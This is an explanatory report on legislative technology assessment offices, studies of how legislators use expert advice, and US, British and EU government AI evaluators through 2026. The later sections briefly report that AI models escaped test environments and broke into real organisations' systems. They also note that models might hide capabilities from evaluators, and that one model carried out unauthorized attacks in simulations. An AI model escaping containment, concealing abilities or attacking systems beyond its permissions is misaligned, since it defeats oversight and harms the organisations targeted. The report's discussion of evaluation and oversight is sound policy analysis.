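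This was realistic, but it based the answer on what Congress had been willing to do in the past rather than on what Congress needed. Graves and Schuman also complained that NAPA had not explained how its new office would choose topics or who would oversee it. A Harvard paper, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, favored both a stronger unit at GAO and a new OTA, each with its own specialties. Congress has adopted neither this proposal nor NAPA's. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), another draft from the biotechnology commission (NSCEB), would create an office with the same name as the one NAPA proposed.

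### Britain and Germany

The British office began in 1989 as a charity funded by donations. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001, so its supporters could point to several years of useful work when they asked for a lasting commitment. Its board is mostly members of the two houses, roughly in proportion to party strength, along with several outside scientists and parliamentary officials.

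The office is best known for its short briefings, traditionally four pages long. An adviser, or often a doctoral student on a fellowship of about three months, reads the research, interviews people in universities, industry, government and campaign groups, and writes a draft, which outside experts then review. The briefing usually just explains what researchers know and where they disagree. A member with no scientific training can read it on the way to a debate, which was rarely possible with an OTA report. But four pages leave little room for original analysis, so a briefing could not have replaced Carter's study of missile defense.

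Germany's office is closer to OTA in the depth of its work. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, set it up on trial in 1990 and made it permanent three years later. The Bundestag contracts a research institute in Karlsruhe to run the office rather than employing the researchers itself. The institute is responsible for the scientific content, and its contract comes up for renewal every few years.

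Any committee or party group in the Bundestag can propose a study. Proposals go to the research committee, where each party group names one member to follow the office's work. These members try to agree on the topics, so a governing coalition does not simply outvote the opposition. The institute then carries out the study, often with reports from outside specialists, and sets out options for action. The committee formally accepts the finished report, and the Bundestag publishes it as one of its own papers.

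The contract separates two powers that critics of OTA thought were too close together. Politicians choose the questions, but they do not hire the analysts or run the office that employs them. The need for agreement gives the opposition a real say over the agenda, but it can also exclude the most contested questions, on which the parties most need a common set of facts. A study that takes a year or more would also often arrive too late for a decision about a new AI model.

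### The Danish experiment with citizens

The Danish parliament created its Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess technologies and encourage public debate about them. Its best-known method was the consensus conference. The organizers recruited about 15 citizens of different ages, occupations and backgrounds, with no special knowledge of the subject and no stake in it. Over two weekends the citizens learned the basics and wrote the questions they wanted answered. They then met for several days in public, questioned experts, and wrote a report with their own conclusions and recommendations.

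The first conference, in 1987, dealt with genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards excluded genetic engineering of animals from a new research program, and admirers of the method often give the conference some of the credit. The political scientist Richard Sclove wanted the United States to adopt the approach. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), written for the Wilson Center, he argued that experts' reports can look neutral but contain hidden value judgments.

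Analysts studying driverless trucks can estimate how many accidents the trucks would prevent and how many drivers would lose their jobs. But somebody has to decide whether the study will also cover the harm to towns that depend on passing drivers, and how much that harm should count against fewer deaths. Experts have no special authority on how to weigh the two, and a report that omits the harm to towns in effect gives it no weight. Sclove also faulted OTA for overlooking how separate technologies act on society together, and for failing to bring in "the informed views of laypeople".

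Former OTA staff objected to the charge. One called it "outrageous" and said OTA's process "was nothing if not participatory". The Congressional Research Service reports that another, Fred Wood, described participation by organized interests as a bedrock principle at OTA, but admitted that it took time and could still fall short of full balance.

The two sides meant different things by participation. Organized interests did help shape OTA's reports, as the staff said. But trucking companies and drivers' unions both have positions to defend, and Sclove is right that people whom no group represents were absent. It is less certain that a citizen panel removes hidden value judgments, because the organizers still choose the citizens, the introductory material and often the list of experts. Fifteen people also cannot represent a country, and their conclusions are better evidence of what ordinary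 people come to think after studying a subject than of what voters want.

Despite the Danish board's work with citizens, parliament ended its legal mandate and regular funding in the budget for 2012, the first after a change of government. The board continued as a private foundation that depends largely on paid projects. In the United States, universities, science museums and other groups formed a network called ECAST in 2010 to run similar exercises. Sadowski and Guston report that ECAST organized the American part of a worldwide consultation led by the Danish board, and that NASA engaged it to consult citizens about a planned asteroid mission. Guston is one of ECAST's leaders. Unlike the old Danish board, ECAST has no backing from a legislature.

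### Why some offices lasted

The surviving offices in Britain and Germany seem to be more closely tied to the routine of their parliaments. In Britain the office is one of parliament's own services and writes for any member. In Germany a standing committee has to choose the topics and accept the reports, so members of every party group regularly have to deal with the office. The Danish board addressed the public as much as parliament, so fewer politicians may have missed it. Neither shared control between parties nor low cost explains survival by itself, because OTA had the same shared control as the British and German offices, and the Danish board was also cheap.

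GAO's unit has a different kind of protection because it is part of a larger agency. Closing it would not let anyone claim to have abolished an agency, and few members of Congress would want to abolish GAO itself and lose its audits and legal opinions. But the last two years have shown that punishing GAO for its rulings on spending also hurts the unit.

These are only five bodies, counting OTA, and they work in very different political systems. In Britain the government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, so a briefing rarely changes the result of a vote and ministers have little reason to fear it. German parties usually govern in coalitions and may later need their current opponents as partners, so they can more easily agree on a shared source of advice. The US Congress writes its own laws and budgets and can defeat a president's program. Advice to Congress can therefore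 matter more, and the people it harms have more reason to attack the adviser.

An office may also survive because it never troubles anyone. *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (Blair, 2021) proposes judging such advice by whether it is authoritative, objective, independent, relevant, useful and timely, but not by how long the office giving it lasts. The European offices have mostly explained technologies to legislators, and have seldom had to declare a company's product dangerous while the company is trying to sell it. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how long an AI evaluator would last if it made such declarations.

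## Statistical studies and experiments on how expert advice is used

Political scientists and economists have tried to measure how often politicians use expert advice and what they would have done without it, which the histories of a few offices cannot show. Some count what legislatures put on record, such as who testifies and which papers a committee cites. Others give information to randomly chosen politicians and observe what they do with it.

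### Who testified after OTA closed

Congress publishes the names of witnesses at its hearings but keeps no list of the reports its members have read. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You sorted by employer the 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. A quarter worked for federal agencies, and about 8% were researchers at universities or think tanks.

When a hearing dealt with a specific bill, researchers' share of the witnesses was 1.9 percentage points lower and membership associations' share was 3.1 points higher, according to the *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*. Ban and colleagues think committees want analysis while they are exploring a subject, and signs of political support once they have a bill to defend. Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, also found that academics made up a smaller share of witnesses as an issue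 matured, using data from 1969 to 2021. If this holds for AI, advisers are most likely to be heard before the parties have written their bills.

Ban and colleagues found that congressional committees that had relied on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) called fewer outside researchers to testify after it closed, although the House committee that cut off OTA's money had expected outside experts to fill part of the gap.

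Between 1990 and 1995 the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology requested 55 OTA reports, while the Small Business committee requested one. Ban and colleagues treated the first two committees as dependent on OTA and compared them with the other House committees. They used a method called "difference-in-differences" to separate the effect of OTA's closure in 1995 from everything else that changed in Congress that year. The method subtracts the change in the committees that made little use of OTA from the change in those that relied on it.

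Suppose, for example, that researchers made up 11% of witnesses at the dependent committees before the closure and 8% afterwards, while their share at the other committees rose from 7% to 8%. The dependent committees lost 3 points and the others gained 1, so the estimated effect of the closure is a drop of 4 points. The actual estimates, measured against the Congress of 1987–88, were:

| Years | Change in researchers' share of witnesses (points) | 95% range | Change in witnesses per hearing |
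|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | +0.1 | −1.2 to +1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1991–92 | +0.4 | −3.5 to +4.3 | 0.0 |
| 1993–94 | +0.6 | −1.5 to +2.8 | −0.2 |
| 1995–96 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.2 | −2.0 |
| 1997–98 | −1.7 | −3.4 to −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 | −5.7 to −1.7 | −1.2 |

Researchers made up 7.3% of witnesses before the closure, so even the smallest drop in their share, in 1997–98, was a 24% decline from that level. The fall in the total number of witnesses is clear only for 1995–96.

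The method assumes that the two groups of committees would have followed parallel trends if OTA had stayed open. The estimates for the years before 1995 are close to zero, which supports this assumption, but the range for 1991–92 is wide enough to include a difference of several points.

The timing is a bigger problem. The largest drop came in the 1995–96 Congress, but OTA was still open for the first nine months of it. The House had also cut its committee staff, who find and prepare witnesses. If the cuts hurt every committee equally, the comparison removes their effect. But technical committees may need their staff more than others do, because a good expert on power grids is harder to find than a trade association that wants to testify. Ban and colleagues suggest that the staff cuts kept committees from making up for the loss of OTA, but the cuts could also have caused part of the drop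 on their own.

The two committees also had new Republican chairs. Robert Walker, who opposed OTA's rescue, took over the science committee and might have invited fewer academics even if OTA had survived. With only two committees that depended on OTA, a change specific to one could explain much of the result, and the usual margins of error tend to understate this risk. A similar study of the Senate would help, because its committees also lost OTA but had different chairs and staff budgets.

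The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much harm the closure did, but better evidence against the hope that outside experts would replace the internal ones. Ban, Park and You (2024) conclude in *Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information* that Congress needs strong resources of its own to summon researchers at all.

### Who asked for OTA's reports

Committees may request reports they don't need. Lewallen (2023), in *Expertise for emerging technology*, studied all the reports OTA published from 1974 to 1995. Almost every committee requested at least one, but a few in each chamber made most of the requests, and these tended to be committees that members considered less prestigious. The requests were not directly connected to the committees' immediate legislative work. Lewallen argues that a report also has symbolic value, because it shows that a committee's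 leaders are important enough for experts to keep them informed.

This would help explain why OTA had many supporters in 1995 but few committed ones. Chairs who wanted to be known for their interest in technology valued its reports, while more powerful committees could do without them. Ban and colleagues used requests to measure how much a committee relied on OTA, but if chairs requested reports partly to raise their profile, the number of requests also reflects their ambition.

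But a report unconnected to a bill may still be useful. OTA's founders wanted Congress to study technologies early, and committees seem most open to analysis before they have a bill. Lewallen's pattern is also only a tendency, since Energy and Commerce, one of the heaviest users, was among the most sought-after House committees.

In a 2016 survey cited in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023), 81% of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

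### What each party cites

An advisory body that serves two parties aims to give them a common set of facts. In *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, an early version of a 2025 *Science* article, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2024) tested how much scientific evidence the parties share. They examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a known political leaning. The share of documents citing any scientific paper rose from 5% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2020.

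Documents from committees under Democratic control were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

The parties work on different subjects, which could explain some of this gap but not all of it. Furnas and colleagues found that a committee that passed from Republicans to Democrats gained 188 citations on average in the next Congress, with no similar jump in the two Congresses before. They also paired documents with very similar content, and those from the left still cited more science.

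The parties also cite different papers. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, traced 191,244 papers cited by committees and think tanks. Of the papers these groups cited at least twice, only 6.7% were cited by both sides.

Part of this low overlap would be expected by chance, because the left cites much more science than the right. If only 8% of all citations came from the right, for example, a paper with two citations would have one from each side 15% of the time, even if nobody paid attention to party. Furnas and Wang calculated the overlap expected by chance by shuffling the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations to each paper the same. This gave 14.1%, so the real overlap is a little under half of what chance would produce.

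The shared papers are concentrated in economics and regulation, taxes and public finance, the cost of health care, and drug prices. They are scarce in environmental governance and in research on gender, race and inequality. Overlap was especially low in computer science, at only 20–25% of the level expected from chance, compared with about half in economics and energy. This is a warning for advisers on AI, but a limited one, because the category covers all of computing and the congressional documents end with the Congress of 2019–20, before today's AI systems existed.

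The age of the shared papers may matter more for AI. When policymakers cited them, they were older than the papers only one side used, and fewer were preprints (papers released before peer review). They were also far more prominent among scientists. Furnas and Wang think both parties may take up evidence only after it has accumulated, and AI evaluators rarely have time to wait for that.

After adjusting for subject, year and several other factors, Furnas and Wang found that think tank documents that cited at least some shared science received 37% more citations from later policy documents, and 65% more for think tanks on the right. The shared science may not be the cause, because a careful author may both choose better evidence and write a more useful document.

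Citation counts have other limits. These studies assign a whole committee document to the majority party, although the minority can call its own witnesses. Furnas and Wang point out that two parties may also cite the same paper for opposite purposes, so a shared citation need not mean agreement. The counts can also miss shared evidence. If GAO summarizes 50 papers and members of both parties rely on its summary, they have used the same science without citing any of those papers. The low overlap therefore does not show that advisory bodies fail to give the parties common facts. A citation also does not show that a paper changed anyone's mind, and an experiment is more useful for testing that.

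### Briefings for state legislators

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, ran such an experiment as an unpaid intern in the legislature of a Southern state (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). It began in 2015 with 76 members of the 99-seat lower house and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Zelizer worked for the house's Veterans Caucus and briefed each member on four of the bills, chosen at random.

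A briefing covered the problem, the current law, and the bill's changes and cost. It came with a one-page summary and did not tell the member what to do. One bill, for example, concerned students training to become military officers. Their extra courses counted toward a limit on state scholarships, so they used up their scholarships before other students. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

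Zelizer then counted how often members cosponsored the bills, which means publicly adding their names in support. Members cosponsored a bill 8.1% of the time without a briefing and 13.5% of the time with one, a gain of about one cosponsor for every 20 briefings. Because the briefings were assigned at random, the members' own interests are unlikely to explain the difference.

The members do not seem to have treated the briefings as mere advertising. One bill contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Members briefed on that bill were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards.

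The briefings worked mainly on members who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured this inclination by how often a member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Members who had rarely done so hardly responded, while among members with average similarity to the sponsor, a briefing raised support from about 5% to 11%. Zelizer concludes that better information can increase polarization because it makes it easier for legislators to act on their existing leanings.

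Zelizer ran another study in 2016, with 81 members and another 16 bills. This time some members heard from the caucus staffer and others from an advocate for a veterans' group. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7 (Zelizer 2018, *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*). Both estimates have standard errors of nearly 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, though it is in the direction one would expect if legislators trust a neutral source more than an interested one.

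The second experiment also tested whether advice spreads. Most members shared a suite with one or two colleagues, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Over both years, a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points for the member who received it and by 3.5 points for an officemate who did not. When both received one, the gain was 11.8 points. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) puts the effect on officemates at 80% of the direct effect. Zelizer later gave a figure of about 60% in an interview with Grossmann, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022).

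Either figure would mean that an adviser who meets one legislator often reaches two. But the evidence comes mostly from the second year. In an analysis of 2015 alone, Zelizer found no effect on officemates who had not been briefed themselves. The effect was also 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor but only 0.3 points on bills that died in committee. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer infers that legislators take cues from officemates late, when they have to decide.

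Christian Fong, another political scientist, found signs of the same habit in Congress. Fong studied members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the new committee's subjects. Because they had already agreed 73% of the time, this settled a fairly large part of their remaining disagreement, Fong told Grossmann. A body that advises only a few committees may therefore influence other members through their colleagues, even if those members never learn where the information came from.

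Veterans' bills are an easy case because they are popular with both parties and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislators also worked part time and had little staff. A one-page summary would probably do less for a US senator who has already taken a public position on AI regulation.

### Research for Brazilian mayors

The largest experiment of this kind involved people who could act on the advice themselves. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a nonpartisan association of Brazilian municipalities to run two experiments, which together covered 2,150 municipalities.

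In the first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would raise test scores. To learn what a real study had found, they could then give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for larger studies, but not for studies from countries more like Brazil. After seeing a result, most officials moved their estimates toward it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials accepted only results that agreed with their existing beliefs.

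The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Several good studies had found that such letters work, and they are cheap to send. About 38% of the invited mayors came. The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was using the letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

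That is the effect on mayors who came. If the invitation made no difference to those who stayed away, it raised adoption among all invited mayors by only about 4 points. An advisory body, too, can inform only the people who turn up.

The session might also have worked without presenting any research. It may have influenced some mayors just by telling them that such letters exist, and Hjort and colleagues concede that a plain recommendation might have had a similar effect. The letters had no organized opponents, and the information came from an association the mayors trusted. A finding that an AI company should delay a product would have neither advantage.

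### When scientists take sides

Many congressional staff had thought that recommendations would put OTA at risk. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested a version of this fear. They showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist, in six versions that ranged from reporting a finding to calling for a particular policy. Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five versions, including one that called for limits on emissions from coal plants. They found the scientist less credible in the sixth, which called for more nuclear power plants.

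Zhang (2023) found a gloomier result in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Zhang told a random subset of 4,260 Americans about the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Donald Trump's supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to read its articles on vaccines when Zhang offered them. They also lost some trust in scientists in general. Biden's supporters gained little or no trust, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

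The two results conflict less than they seem to. Readers learn little about a climate scientist from a call to limit coal emissions beyond what they had already assumed, whereas an institution's endorsement of a candidate shows them which party it wants to win. The nuclear post fits this explanation because it may have surprised readers who expected a different position from a climate scientist.

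Zhang also reported effects separately for each candidate's supporters. A loss of trust on one side is easy to miss in an average over everybody, and Kotcher and colleagues had only about 200 readers for each version of the post. The two studies also used different messengers. Readers can dismiss one scientist's opinion as personal, but *Nature* selects and publishes the work of thousands of other scientists, so doubts about its fairness can spread to those scientists.

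The two experiments varied several things at once, so they don't show which difference mattered most. A better test would have the same organization recommend a policy to one group and a candidate to another. For now, the evidence suggests that advisers can sometimes recommend a policy without losing credibility, and that they should stay out of elections. But both experiments tested members of the public, who have less reason to hold a recommendation against an adviser than a legislator whose bill fails because of it.

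### How far people trust scientists and AI evaluators

Advisers can also lose trust through no action of their own. In a 2025 survey of 31,062 US adults, 36% had high trust in scientists, down from 58% in 2020. The share is higher when surveys also count moderate confidence. The Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, including 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans.

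The people who write policy also differ by party in how much they trust scientists. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 political professionals and public servants, and found that 96% of the Democrats and 64% of the Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, but only 44% and 10% trusted them completely. The professionals in both parties trusted scientists more than their party's voters did, so polls of the public may make legislators look more hostile to science than they are.

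In the same survey, 61% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans rated the National Academies "very trustworthy" on matters of public policy. Having an established scientific institution appoint the members of a new AI body, in the hope of making it credible, might therefore reassure one party and do little for the other.

There is less evidence about who people think should judge AI. Pew reported in 2025 that 62% of the US public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The AI experts Pew surveyed were only slightly more trusting. In a Gallup survey from the same year, most Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, and fewer wanted the government or the companies to do it.

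This gives an evaluator some reason to keep its distance from both. But it is easy to favor independent experts in general, and the surveys do not show whether people would still trust a particular evaluator after it had criticized a product they liked or cleared one they feared. The surveys also asked the public, whereas an evaluator's fate may depend more on a few legislators and officials.

### Where the counts and the experiments agree

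The evidence is most consistent on what happens when a legislature loses its own source of information. Some years before Zelizer's first experiment, the same state legislature had abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs as part of a wider reorganization. The share of veterans' bills cosponsored by the median member of the lower house then fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, with no comparable fall in support for other bills. As in Congress after 1995, members do not seem to have found a substitute. The decline could have had other causes, but Zelizer later showed by experiment that one staffer with a one-page summary could raise support for such bills again, which makes a lack of information a more plausible explanation.

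Both kinds of evidence also suggest that information alone does not bring opponents together. The parties in Congress cite more science than they used to, but they mostly cite different science, and the briefings mainly influenced legislators who were already sympathetic. In another of Zelizer's experiments, support for bills appeared to divide less along party lines when legislators discussed them in a group. An AI evaluator might therefore do better to brief members of both parties together than to send each of them the same report.

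## Government AI evaluators in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The United States and Britain both announced government AI evaluators in early November 2023, and the European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024. All three are part of the executive they advise, and none has a bipartisan board like OTA's. The American evaluator has had little money and unstable leadership. Britain's has several times the budget and publishes findings about American models. The EU's has legal powers that the others lack.

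### Three names for the American center

The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The British institute still lists both evaluations among its publications.

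In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to NIST. Lutnick complained at the time that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long. By replacing "safety" with "innovation" in the name, he signaled to companies that the center would be their partner, not a future regulator. The center kept testing American models under voluntary agreements, but its published work shifted toward China. Since then, every evaluation of a named model on its news list has been of a Chinese one.

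In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The order gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change seems to signal little about the center's mission, but it does show that the president's preferences affect even the language of technical agencies. NIST, whose job includes settling technical terms, is now asking for comments on a draft guide to evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can do.

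### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The Associated Press also reports that the government hired and fired a director within days. But *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork when a department official thanked him for being willing to serve and said the department had decided on someone else.

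Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the post was still vacant, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was covering it alongside his own job.

The Burns episode points to a difficulty that any AI evaluator will face. Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned how at the few companies that build them. Anthropic's rivals might reasonably worry about a director who used to work there. But if an administration can veto candidates because it dislikes a former employer, the center will have fewer good candidates, and those who take the job will know they can lose it for the same reason. A published rule on conflicts of interest, applied to former employees of every developer,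 would address the rivals' concern without allowing such vetoes.

### The halt to publication

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. At the time, concern was growing that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

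This reason for secrecy is plausible, but it came from the Journal's sources. The White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but did not confirm or explain the pause. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

The pause was also incomplete. On July 17 the center published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Six days later the center and the British institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

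The joint assessment used the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the British institute had used to test Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a second test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The text does not name the American models.

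So the center could still publish detailed results on offensive cyber skills, as long as the model was Chinese. Sensitivity alone does not explain very well why it treated American models differently. The public record fits two possible explanations. The American models may have been much more capable, so details about them would help attackers more, or the administration may have been content to publish results in which American companies led.

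The public's loss is hard to judge, because the center had not been publishing reports on named American models since it was first renamed. The halt may mainly have prevented reports that the center would otherwise have started to publish, just as the models became more dangerous.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center had shown businesses the security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Under the administration's own AI plan, the center was supposed to test whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House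 committee that studies competition with China, cited reports that the center had dropped such results from its latest evaluations, and asked Lutnick why (Khanna, 2026).

A Republican and a Democrat both defended the center, which is encouraging because the parties in Congress seldom rely on the same science. But both letters drew heavily on its work on China. A center that publishes only about a rival country's products may become popular with both American parties but lose credibility abroad.

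### An executive order and an unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave much of the responsibility for testing to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order directs three officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models: the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The head of CAISSI is not among them. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

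The agencies set a secret threshold of cyber ability, and the NSA's director decides whether a model exceeds it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The developer may refuse the request. The NSA's director also decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

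Keeping the test questions secret has a technical advantage, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them or to hide what they can do. A list of successful attacks could also help criminals. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the same official helps set the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the process. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

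Suppose the threshold is 60 points and a company on good terms with the White House submits a model that scores 61. If the agencies then raise the threshold to 62, they might have a sound technical reason or they might be doing the company a favor, and nobody outside the process could tell which. Even the company's competitors, who have the strongest motive to complain, would not know that the threshold had moved.

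The administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies for information about it. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the suit raised the possibility that officials could use the framework to hide corruption. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but around the end of October Cairncross's office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

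Nothing in these reports shows corruption. But because the administration has not published rules for testing models, it has no easy way to answer the accusation, even if its tests are honest.

CAISSI meanwhile continued to issue general advice. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing voluntary guidance on how to keep AI models from escaping their test environments, after several companies' models had broken into real organizations' systems during the summer. The agencies asked developers to work more with "independent, external auditors" (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*), while the government kept its own testing rules secret.

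### Money, law and what the companies want

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer puts its actual funds at about $15 million, because a federal technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years. The Associated Press says the British institute's budget is about eight times the $10 million, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times the center's funding. The two ratios are consistent once the loan is counted, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

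No law requires CAISSI to exist. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act to change this. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, but it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. It would also give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

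Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer reports that House rules bar such a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. That amount would double the center's present appropriation but would be only a third more than the $15 million it has this year. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a budget bill.

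The bill orders a study of whether to move the center from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, since Commerce exists to promote economic growth and its officials may be reluctant to hear that a profitable product is dangerous. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have the center license private auditors of AI models. Congress was also considering a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for a committee to act on that bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

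A law would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee that anyone listens to it. In Boswell's comparison of British agencies, the Food Standards Agency had a legal duty to publish its advice and still lost powers. Obernolte's bill would mainly make the center more stable. Experts may be more willing to join if the next commerce secretary cannot simply rename or close it.

AI companies have asked for a stronger center. OpenAI called for strengthening it in early June, a week before the Journal's report, and by August had also asked policymakers to increase its funding. Google, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements with the center, although in May the Commerce Department removed the web page describing them and gave no explanation.

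These requests are some evidence that the companies find the center competent, but the companies also have other reasons to want it. Government testers give them free expertise and a reply to critics who say nobody checks their products. A trusted federal evaluator could also strengthen the case against separate state rules, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft combines a stronger center with provisions to override many state AI laws. An evaluator should therefore welcome support from the companies it tests but not treat that support as proof of its independence.

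### Britain's AI Security Institute

Formally, the British institute is no more secure than CAISI. No act of Parliament created it, it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and developers give it access voluntarily. The Conservatives founded it, and Labour replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025, seven months after taking office. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. This narrowed the range of harms it would study, but its name still referred to danger, unlike the American center's.

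Its publications in 2026 are far more extensive than CAISSI's. It posted about 40 items between the start of February and late October, including test results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July it reported that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

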